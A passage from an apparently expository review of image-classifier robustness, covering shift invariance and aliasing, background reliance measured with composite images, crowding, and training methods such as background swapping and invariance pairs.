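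Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced ImageNet networks' preference for texture over shape. On images where the two conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, an ordinary network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove for a simple convolutional network that ordinary training learns both invariant and spurious features, and learns the spurious one faster when it is more strongly correlated with the label. They also show that training with the practical penalty for invariant risk minimisation does not learn new features, so its success depends on what the network learned in ordinary training beforehand,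 and stopping that training too early limits the result. Their remedy repeatedly separates out the images that the current network gets wrong, trains on them to learn further features, and keeps training on the rest to retain the earlier ones.

Sometimes a network computes useful features and then loses them before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and significantly improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several standard tests.

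*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that a single feature in the final representation can mix information about the object and the background, unlike the clean separation that Qiu and colleagues observed. A new last layer must then either keep the feature, including its background information, or reduce its weight and lose part of the object. The paper attributes part of the problem to pooling. Before pooling, the bird and the water are in different parts of the feature map, so a mechanism that weights locations can select the bird. Pooling then adds their contributions together. This makes the output less dependent on where the bird is, but it can also make the background harder to ignore.

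## Tests that move the object within the image

Moving a photograph by a single pixel sometimes changes the label a convolutional network gives it, even when the network averages its last feature map over all locations, which should make the answer the same wherever the object is. This usually happens because most networks discard part of each feature map between the convolutions and the final average.

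### Why convolution should work and downsampling breaks it

Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s was a forerunner of modern convolutional networks, wrote that shifting a pattern would not affect the response of the final layer. The map of responses in a convolutional layer shifts with the input, and averaging over the whole map removes the effect of the shift. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that a network built this way is invariant to shifts of any image, even one unlike the training images, as long as it computes every layer at every pixel.

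Most networks don't do this, because it takes too much computation. Instead they downsample, for example by keeping only every second value of a map, or by max-pooling in pairs, which replaces each pair of neighbouring values with the larger one. Max-pooling turns the row 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 into 0,1,0,1. If the row is first shifted one step to the left, with the 0 from the left end moved to the right end, the pairs change and the result is 1,1,1,1. The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so averaging over the whole map at the end does not remove the effect of the shift.

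*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) separates max-pooling into two steps. The first takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, which turns 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 into 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1. Shifting the input shifts this output without changing its values. The second step keeps every other value, so the result is either 0,1,0,1 or 1,1,1,1, depending on which half it keeps. This is aliasing, the same effect that makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards, and it happens when samples are too far apart to follow a rapidly changing signal.

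The standard remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it. In the table, each value becomes a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (1/4 each) before every other value is dropped.

| Stage | Original row | Row shifted by one step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) |
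| Max-pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (average 0.75) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (average 0.75) |
| Then keep only values above 0.8 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (average 0) |

Blurring makes the two averages equal, but neural networks apply a threshold or a similar non-linear operation after most layers, and this can bring the difference back, as the last row shows. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example.

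The effect also builds up, since each downsampling step multiplies the spacing between samples. In InceptionResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, the combined downsampling factor is 60, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the answer unchanged. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the outputs of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the share grew with depth.

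### Measures and kinds of shift

Consistency is the probability that a classifier gives a random image the same label after a random shift from a given set. The share of predictions that change is one minus the consistency. A stricter, worst-case measure is the share of images whose label stays the same under every shift in the set. The two measures can differ a lot. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 2.4% of images, but 6.6% of images changed label under at least one such shift.

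Both measures count a wrong label as a success if it stays the same under shifts, whereas worst-case accuracy counts only the images that the network labels correctly under every shift. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested every point on a grid of transformations and found that an ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76% to 31%. The grid combined shifts of up to 24 pixels with rotations of up to 30 degrees, so the drop does not reflect position alone. A coarse grid seems to find most failures, since *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only slightly lower accuracy with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations.

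The result also depends on what happens at the edge of the image. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave on one side return on the other, as in the row above. No information is lost, which makes exact proofs possible, but no camera produces such images. In a realistic shift, which resembles a small turn of the camera, the experimenter takes a slightly different crop of a larger photograph, so one column of pixels disappears and a new one enters.

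Both kinds move the whole scene, so these tests say nothing about a classifier that uses the position of one thing relative to another.

### One-pixel shifts in convolutional networks

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the crop test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it to fit the network, and compared its label with the label for a square one pixel away. In the embedding test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a black 224-by-224-pixel frame, and moved it by one pixel. People could not see the difference in either test.

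For VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases in the crop test and in 11% to 29% in the embedding test. The often-quoted figure of 30% therefore comes from small pictures in large frames, which were not in the networks' training data. When the embedded picture was close to the usual input size, the modern networks' labels changed only about 10% of the time.

All these networks had trained on random crops, so their training included many photographs in slightly different positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches a network to be stable only for images similar to those in its training set. Photographers tend to frame a subject in similar ways, so almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can fit such pictures without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

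To test this explanation, they measured how typical each test photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours among the training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical in nearly 30% of cases, even in the crop test. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, data augmentation made networks more stable mainly for the kinds of resizing and shifting used in training.

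### What blurring achieves

Zhang added blurring before the downsampling steps of several standard networks and retrained them on ImageNet. Three increasingly strong blurs raised ResNet50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers instead raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2.

The gain in accuracy surprised Zhang, because blurring removes detail. He suggests that blurring acts as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a network from fitting chance features of its training images. The gain may not come from invariance to position, since the strongest blur also lowered the error rate on images damaged by noise, fog and similar effects from 60.6% to 58.1%.

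Blurring did not make the networks fully stable. When Azulay and Weiss repeated their tests on Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels for embedded pictures of an unfamiliar size, and up to 20% for atypical photographs in the crop test.

They also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with no downsampling. It was exactly invariant, even for image sizes that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was about 80%, close to that of a similar network with downsampling. Fixing the lack of invariance therefore made little difference to accuracy on ordinary test images. For larger images, a network without downsampling would need too much computation.

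### Large training sets and realistic shifts

Shifman and Weiss tested whether networks become stable if they train on enough varied images, as some researchers expected. They used OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions from two billion pairs, and DINOv2. They also tested AFC, a convolutional network designed to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. The test images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully in view, and the crop moved by up to one pixel in each direction.

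They checked the internal representation as well as the label. They used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted it as changed if a shift led to a different match. The table gives the percentage of images for which at least one shift changed the result.

| Network | Most similar picture changes | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 43.0 | 14.6 |
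| DINOv2 | 37.6 | 6.6 |
| AFC | 10.2 | 2.7 |

The paper's abstract gives 11% for AFC and about 40% for the two large models. AFC fails because its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts. A realistic shift brings in a new column of pixels, and nothing in the design prevents those pixels from affecting the output.

The 40% figure matters less for a classifier than for someone who uses the representation to search for similar pictures, because the label stayed the same in most of these cases. Several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to the photograph, in which case a tiny change in the representation is enough to change which one is most similar. Larger shifts affect labels more. Among shifts of up to nine pixels, at least one changed DINOv2's label for 15.8% of images.

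Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining:

1. Consider every crop of 140 by 140 pixels within the image.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on its own pixels.
3. Pass the crop with the highest score to the network and ignore the rest.

After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still available with the same scores, so the same one is usually selected. The selection can change only if that crop was close to the edge or a new crop scores better. Images 224 pixels wide have 85 possible crop positions in each direction. If the selected crop is equally likely to be at any of them, the probability that it stays the same under every one-pixel shift is at least (83/87)², or 91%. In practice, the most similar picture stayed the same for about 95% of images with DINOv2, because neighbouring crops often lead to the same picture. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the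 minimum probability of selecting the same crop drops to 42%.

The score used to choose the crop doesn't have to locate the object. A filter of random numbers worked about as well as one that responds to large blobs, because stability requires only that the choice of crop be repeatable. Cropping reduces accuracy because the network receives less of the photograph. With the random filter, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, and that of ConvNeXt-T, a smaller convolutional network, from 78.3% to 73.3%. Larger crops would preserve more accuracy but give a weaker guarantee.

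### Vision transformers

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and repeatedly combine information across them. Most vision transformers also add a position code to each patch, a set of numbers that depends on where the patch was. A shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch, and a shift of 16 pixels gives the same contents a different code. This design has less built-in tolerance to shifts than convolution.

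*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) removes these sources of instability from XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. It drops the position codes and filters the signal around each downsampling and non-linear step. It keeps XCiT's form of attention, the operation that combines patches, because its output shifts along with the image. Across all 169 cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 70.9% for the original XCiT and 81.3% for the new version.

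The new version also did best under realistic shifts, while a standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy. Another method, which chooses the sampling grid based on the image, gave perfect consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts but only 94.0% for half-pixel ones. Training with the filtering took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original network on the same machine, although memory limits also forced Michaeli and Soudry to process fewer images at a time.

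### Vision-language models

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked vision-language models questions about photographs, then shifted the photographs cyclically 4 to 16 pixels left or right. Among five open models, at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 11% to 24% of images. On a smaller sample, the figure was 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any single shift changed 4% to 8% of the answers. Stronger models have since replaced both commercial models, so these results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

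Some of these changes are not mistakes, because a cyclic shift can cut an object at the edge and put its two halves on opposite sides of the image, which makes it harder to say how many objects there are. On another set of questions, shifts affected 31% of images when the task was counting or reading text but only 14% when it was recognising the scene.

*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger movements. It placed a single coloured shape in each of 81 cells in turn, so the shape could move almost 600 pixels across an image 672 pixels wide. Only the shape moved, and the plain background gave the model no surroundings to help or distract it.

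The effect of position depended on the model and the question. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly 97% of the time overall, but only 83% and 90% of the time in the two top corners, and 100% in almost all of the lower cells. Molmo was nearly perfect everywhere except in the top right corner. Position mattered more for a harder question, whether the surface was matte or glossy. On this question, where guessing would give 50%, LLaVA-NeXT 13B's accuracy fell from 81% near the centre to 45% towards the corners. Large movements can therefore affect accuracy even in very simple images, but a model can also remain accurate under nearly all of them.

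A vision-language model must keep some information about position, because people also ask it where things are. When Rizzoli and colleagues asked which of nine regions contained the object, the best model was right 62% of the time. CLIP, which only matches images with text, scored 14%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It still named shapes correctly 95% of the time.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) traces some of these answers to the position codes. Mirroring the codes inside the vision transformer reversed 77.0% to 89.3% of answers about left and right in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B. Some reversals may come from the disruption itself, and the codes explained far fewer of the answers about up and down. Still, removing the codes to make object recognition more stable, as Michaeli and Soudry did, could take away information that these models need.

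### Do the failures concentrate on uncertain images?

If a network gives "stop sign" 51% and "speed limit sign" 49%, a trivial change can reverse its answer, which was unreliable to begin with. Many failures follow this pattern. Azulay and Weiss found that labels changed less often when a network was confident, although similarity to the training images predicted this stability better. Rosenfeld and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between a vision-language model's confidence and the stability of its answers.

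The unstable answers were also wrong more often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those where no visual change affected its answer. These stable cases made up 71% of the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest. The visual changes included resizing and rotation, so shifts account for only part of the instability.

Low confidence doesn't explain every change in a model's answer. Shifman and Weiss show a photograph of a golf ball for which DINOv2's probability of the correct label changes drastically between crops a few pixels apart, although the whole ball is visible in each. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a question about butterflies where a two-pixel shift changed the answer from "yes" to "no", with large jumps in the probabilities rather than small changes around 50%. These examples show that a model's confidence on a single crop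 can depend on where the object happens to be, though they were selected and so don't show how common such cases are. Comparing the answers for several crops is safer than relying on the confidence from one.

### Does greater consistency bring greater accuracy?

The table gives the percentage consistency and accuracy of networks before and after changes meant to make them more stable. Researchers measured consistency differently across experiments, so only figures within a row are comparable. The first two rows give accuracy on randomly shifted images, and the others give it on ordinary test images.

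| Network and change | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG on CIFAR-10, trained without shifts, strongest blur | 88.1 → 98.1 | 87.4 → 93.0 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, trained with shifts, strongest blur | 96.6 → 98.8 | 93.8 → 93.2 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free version | 91.4 → 99.5 | 82.0 → 81.8 |
| DINOv2, crop selection with random filter | 97.6 → 99.5 | 84.1 → 82.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, crop selection with random filter | 96.1 → 99.1 | 78.3 → 73.3 |

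The only large gain is in the first row, where the test images contained shifts that the training images did not. Built-in stability made up for the missing examples, as the theory about sample size predicts. When Zhang included shifts in training, more blur made VGG's answers more consistent but slightly less accurate. His ResNet50 on ImageNet improved slightly in both consistency and accuracy, so improving one does not always reduce the other.

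The VGG network trained with shifts but without blur gave different labels to two shifted copies of the same image 3.4% of the time. Yet it correctly classified 93.8% of shifted images and 93.4% of unshifted ones, so shifting the images did not lower its overall accuracy. Making such a network consistent means that it gives shifted copies the same label, but that label may be wrong.

The benefit is much clearer in worst-case accuracy, which Michaeli and Soudry raised by more than ten points with almost no change in average accuracy. Worst-case accuracy matters if an attacker can choose the object's position, or if a car's camera films the same sign from slightly different angles and the software must label it consistently. Approximate invariance is enough for accuracy on single photographs taken in the usual way. Azulay and Weiss warn that requiring exact invariance for every possible image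 could lower accuracy where photographers' habits make an object's position or size informative.

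## Tests that change what surrounds the object

Shifting a photograph moves the stop sign and the crowd together, so it cannot show whether a classifier uses the crowd. For that, an experimenter has to change the crowd and leave the sign as it was. The usual way is to build a composite image:

1. Mark the pixels that belong to the sign.
2. Cut the sign out, then blank everything else or paste the sign onto another photograph, such as an empty road.
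3. Give the classifier both versions and compare its answers.

The reverse test removes the sign and keeps the crowd. If the classifier still outputs "stop sign" more often than chance, it has learned that crowds predict stop signs. But it may give the crowd little weight when the sign is clearly visible, so only the composite shows whether it relies on the crowd in pictures that contain a sign.

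### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They called this collection ImageNet-9 and made several versions of it, using a segmentation program to separate objects from backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training images. Random guessing would give 11%.

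| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on composites, background from the same class | Trained on composites, background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Background from the same class | 73.8 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
| Background from a random class | 53.6 | 51.4 | 71.5 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| Background without the object | 40.5 | 41.6 | 14.6 |

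The network trained on original photographs was 20 points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap and use it to measure reliance on the background. The cut-outs have the same rough edges in both sets of composites, so the edges cannot explain the gap. Accuracy was 32 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs, but 12 of those points were already lost when the object was pasted onto a different background of the right class.

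They also report that the network needs the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it classifies the original correctly but the random-background composite incorrectly. The same caution applies to this figure, because some of these errors must come from cutting and pasting. The object's own background misled the network in only about 3% of the original photographs. So the background helped far more often than it hurt in photographs like those the network was trained on.

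Backgrounds chosen to mislead cause many more errors. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These figures show how often someone could fool the network by searching for a misleading background, not how often such combinations appear in ordinary photographs.

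Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such backgrounds by 18 points and made accuracy almost constant, at 71% to 75% on every test set that showed the object. Accuracy on the original photographs fell by nearly 13 points. Most of that loss came from training on composites of any kind rather than from losing the background as a cue, because a network trained on composites with matching backgrounds, which could still use the background as a cue, did only two points better on the originals.

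The gap also depends on the training set. It was 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained on a larger collection with the same nine labels, and 6.0 for one trained on all of ImageNet with its 1,000 labels. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer labels nor more images explained much of the difference.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs ImageNet-9 composites that show the same cut-out at the same place and size, one on a background from its own class and the other on a random background. It uses these pairs to compare individual answers as well as averages.

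### Better networks know more about backgrounds and need them less

Sehwag and colleagues, who proposed background invariance as a principle, tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs. In their first test, they covered the object with a white patch. ResNet-18 correctly labelled 74.3% of the unaltered photographs and 0.89% of the covered ones. A much larger network, trained on about a billion images, scored 87.4% and 5.88%. Guessing among the 1,000 possible labels would be correct 0.1% of the time.

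Replacing the background while keeping the object lowered the networks' accuracy considerably, which shows that they were not ignoring the surroundings. Accuracy fell less for the networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs, although these networks were also the best at classifying images from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-9.

These two trends are compatible, because a better network may extract more evidence from both the sign and the crowd (the two terms in the earlier sum *a*·*s* + *b*·*c*). When the evidence from the sign is stronger, the crowd can change the decision in fewer pictures. The networks also classified most new photographs correctly while violating the principle, which confirms on real images that a network can generalise within the same distribution without following it.

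The size of the drop in accuracy depends on what replaces the background. On VOC12, another collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textures. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% on white backgrounds and to 74% on textures. A white background mainly removes context, whereas a texture also adds a pattern that may resemble something the network has learned to recognise. If a brick wall replaces the crowd, for example, the bricks may cause part of any change in the network's answer.

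Filling the hole left by an object raises the same problem. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) filled it with realistic scenery, and six representative networks then gave the missing object's label for 13.3% of the backgrounds on average, well above the 1% to 6% in the experiment with white patches. The gap may be partly due to the different networks and photographs, but a large white patch is also a strange object that may lead networks to choose other labels.

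### Backgrounds that fit less and less

A random background may suit an object well or not at all. For each background, Bersch and colleagues therefore ranked the ImageNet classes by their distance from the class that originally appeared in front of it. If they had removed a hen, other birds came early in the ranking. To measure distance, they compared the weights for each class in the final layers of ten trained networks, and treated classes with similar weights as close. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds and tested 35 networks on the resulting 953,862 composites.

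For every network, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest and furthest classes, with no sudden drop at any point. But the result depends on how distance is measured. The curve had a different shape when Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by the meanings of their names, using a dictionary of word relations.

The trend also did not hold for every background. Some backgrounds made unrelated objects easier to recognise, and these were more often man-made settings than nature scenes. Roads are man-made, so the average over all backgrounds may be a poor predictor of how well a classifier recognises a stop sign at a street corner.

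The study by Bersch and colleagues has the most thorough controls for size, placement and edges. They chose the size and position of each object without regard to the distance and checked 18 properties of the composites, none of which had a correlation with the distance above 0.027. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points across the networks, and by 9.9 points after they adjusted for placement, size and the difficulty of each background and each cut-out. They also measured the jumps in brightness and colour along the pasted edge in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Adjusting for these changed the slope only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks. They could not separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance, such as a cut-out whose lighting or viewing angle suits some scenes better than others.

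Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer. In some of its errors, many of the image patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. The correct label was among the network's five most likely in 98.7% of these cases. They tried a rule that can replace the network's first choice with its second when the patches supporting the second form a tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, though they chose the rule's settings on the same images. Most of the decline in accuracy with distance came from other errors, in which few patches indicated the object at all. So a background can both outweigh evidence the network has found and prevent the network from finding it.

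### A foreign object in the scene

Replacing a whole background is a larger change than adding or removing a crowd. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) made a change closer to the smaller kind by pasting one object into an otherwise unaltered photograph. They tested object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. When they moved an elephant around a living room, the detector sometimes missed it and once labelled it a chair. The detector also stopped reporting cups and books elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to couch.

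Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the effect on the original objects by moving a pasted object across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes before and after the change and counted the scene as disturbed if the average overlap of boxes with the same label was below 50%. This happened at 20.6% of positions, but in many of them the pasted object hid part of another. The figure fell to 6.7% when they left out positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original object's box, and to 4.5% when they kept only positions without any overlap, so occlusion explains much of the disturbance but not all of it.

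Part of the remainder may be specific to detectors. Unlike classifiers, they usually discard a box that overlaps a more confident one, so losing one box can bring back another and start a chain of changes across the picture. But Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe how features from neighbouring regions can mix, which could affect classifiers too. One detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label changed to "dog".

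An elephant in a living room may also be a combination absent from the detector's training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that no one can expect training images to contain every pair of objects, and that people cope without having seen every pair. They nevertheless repeated the test by copying an object to another place in the same photograph, so that every kind of object in the picture already belonged there. The detector made similar errors, such as labelling a cow's foot next to a television as a remote control. Unfamiliar pairs are therefore unlikely to explain all the errors, though the positions were still unusual and the evidence consists of a few examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not control for the pasted edges, and they acknowledge that abrupt borders may be unlike anything in the training photographs.

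Removing an object from an image avoids the outline left by pasting one in, but the gap must be filled artificially. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reports a test in which researchers replaced seals in photographs with plausible ice. The detector then found no seal in 36 of 44 images, so it had mostly relied on the animals rather than the ice. In some images with several seals, removing one raised the detector's confidence in another. A nearby object can therefore lower a detector's confidence in another object, even when both are of the same kind.

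### Crowding

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, ran a much simpler test. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise even-numbered handwritten digits, each alone on a black background, then tested them with one or two other symbols, called flankers, beside the digit. All the symbols were the same size and none covered the digit, so neither scale nor occlusion can explain the networks' errors. The black background also avoids the artificial edges that pasting an object into a scene can leave.

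Networks trained on single digits did worse when more symbols flanked the target digit and when those symbols were closer to it. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this mainly to pooling, which merges the responses to neighbouring symbols. Flanking odd digits interfered slightly more than handwritten characters from other alphabets, which look less like the targets. Printed letters interfered most, even though they resemble handwritten digits least. They contain about twice as many white pixels, so the amount of clutter matters as well as its similarity to the target.

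Adding flankers to the training images did not make networks robust to flankers at every distance. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on even digits with the same odd digit on both sides, always 120 pixels away. The networks then recognised digits better with flankers at that distance than on their own. When the distance doubled to 240 pixels, accuracy fell below that for single digits. The flankers were random odd digits, unrelated to the label, so the networks had become used to one arrangement rather than learned a spurious cue. A classifier trained only on stop signs with people standing right beside them could likewise do worse when the people stand a few steps away.

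Volokitin and colleagues conclude that a network would have to train on every possible arrangement to handle all clutter, which is impractical. But their training set contained only one spacing. In ImageNet-9, the network trained on many random backgrounds coped well with unseen combinations in the test set. Training on varied clutter may therefore teach a tolerance that training on fixed clutter does not, though a background behind an object is a different kind of clutter from a digit beside it.

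They also tested a network modelled on the retina, which samples the middle of the image finely and the rest more coarsely. After training on single digits, one version could recognise a digit pasted into a photograph of a place if the digit was near the centre, but an ordinary convolutional network could not. The comparison is not quite fair, because the retina-like network received the centre at full resolution, while the ordinary network received the whole 1,920-pixel image shrunk to 60 pixels, which leaves a 120-pixel digit less than four pixels wide.

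### How people compare

Volokitin and colleagues took the idea from human vision. In a typical crowding experiment, people look at a cross in the middle of a screen while an object flashes to one side, too briefly for them to move their eyes. They can name the object when it is alone but not when others are close to it, although nothing covers it. As in the networks, the effect depends on how close and how similar the objects are. In people, it also grows with the object's distance from the point they are looking at. There is little crowding at that point, so a person who cannot make out a sign among other things can look straight at it. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is to crop the picture to the object.

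People also use the background to recognise objects, according to earlier research cited by Xiao and colleagues, who note that it may be indispensable when an object is blurred or distorted. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a 1972 experiment by Biederman as evidence that people recognise objects out of context but take longer to do so. Surroundings therefore affect human recognition, yet people can still recognise an elephant in a living room. This counts against the claim that a system must ignore surroundings completely in order to generalise, even under distribution shift.

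Xiao and colleagues think their networks depend on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs without the background. That is plausible, but they did not show people the composites, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

The composites can also serve as training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe a way to produce them without outlining every object by hand:

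1. Lay a coarse grid over a few hundred training images and mark the squares that contain the object. Train a small network on these to find the object in all the other images.
2. Cut out each object and let an image generator fill the hole, which gives a complete background.
3. During training, pick an object, then pick a class at random and take a background from that class. Resize, move and rotate the object, paste it onto the background, and keep the object's label.

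Choosing backgrounds by class removes the need to label them. If nearly all waterbirds are in front of water, choosing at random between the two classes of bird is almost the same as choosing at random between water and land.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. For the second column of figures, the training set had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

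| Training | With mismatched images | Without mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Earlier method by Chang and colleagues, with exact outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Background swapping | about 93 | 92.2 |

Last-layer retraining fails unless it is given mismatched images. Background swapping avoids this requirement by creating them, and it needed the grid markings for only 287 images, about 5% of the training set.

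The quality of the cut-outs mattered more than the quality of the filling. Using the image's average colour as filling, instead of the generator's output, lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Accuracy barely dropped when the markings included some background, but it dropped sharply when they missed the edges of the bird, perhaps because the parts left on the background then appeared with the wrong label.

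Waterbirds suits this method unusually well, because its test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds, where the gains were smaller and less consistent. In the easiest version, the method's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. In the version where overall accuracy was lowest, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%. On their own set of generated vehicle pictures, it rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. None of the three sets consists of ordinary photographs.

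They also tested Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, on Waterbirds without further training. It reached 70.6% accuracy on the worst group when told to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction. An instruction can thus reduce reliance on the background, but here it was less effective than training.

### Training on pairs

In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) use far fewer composites. They make pairs of images that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same bird on water and on land, and train the network to treat both images alike, using the definition of invariance as a training signal.

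The method compares how the network arrives at its answer, and not only the answer. Let *z*(*d*) be the strength of feature *d* in the last internal layer and *w*(*k*,*d*) the weight of that feature in the score for label *k*. The feature's contribution to that score is

*R*(*k*,*d*) = *w*(*k*,*d*) · *z*(*d*).

Suppose a crowd feature has strength 1 in one image of a pair and 0 in the other, and its weight for "stop sign" is 0.5. Its contribution to the "stop sign" score then differs by 0.5 between the images. Training can remove this difference by making the network stop computing the feature or by setting the feature's weights to zero. If only the weights change, the network still contains information about the crowd.

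Each round of training has two steps:

1. Adjust the network so that the contributions become more similar within each pair. A second term keeps images with different labels apart, because otherwise the network could satisfy the first by treating all images alike.
2. Adjust the network to classify the ordinary training images. If the share of pairs that receive two different labels is at or above a threshold, reduce this adjustment to a fixed fraction of the first one. If the share is below the threshold, allow it to be up to twice as large.

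With a threshold of 10% and a fraction of one tenth, the ordinary training signal has little influence until the network gives both members the same label in more than 90% of pairs.

Surner and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds without mismatched training images. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3%. Forty pairs gave 83.9%, and 1,208 pairs gave 87.0%. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and ignore the bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7%. The method has no built-in preference for objects over backgrounds, and what the network learns to ignore depends on which pairs are chosen.

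The method worked less well on the blond-hair task from CelebA, where gender is the cue. Surner and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differed in the person's apparent gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, while Group DRO, which used a full set of gender labels, reached 88.9%. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Changing a person's apparent gender tends to change the hairstyle too, and the generator leaves traces of its own. The network learns to ignore these differences as well, including some that help it recognise hair.

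## Evidence from ordinary photographs and systems in use

Composites show how classifiers respond when an experimenter swaps the background, but cameras rarely produce such pictures. Ordinary photographs show real scenes without cut edges. They are harder to compare, though, because those with different surroundings usually also differ in viewpoint, distance and light.

### High accuracy from a few pixels

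Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested how little of an image a classifier needs. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. Train a network on whole images.
2. In each training and test image, hide the pixel whose loss least reduces the network's confidence in its own answer, and repeat.
3. Keep the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, and set all others to zero.
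4. Train a new network on the reduced training images and test it on the reduced test images.

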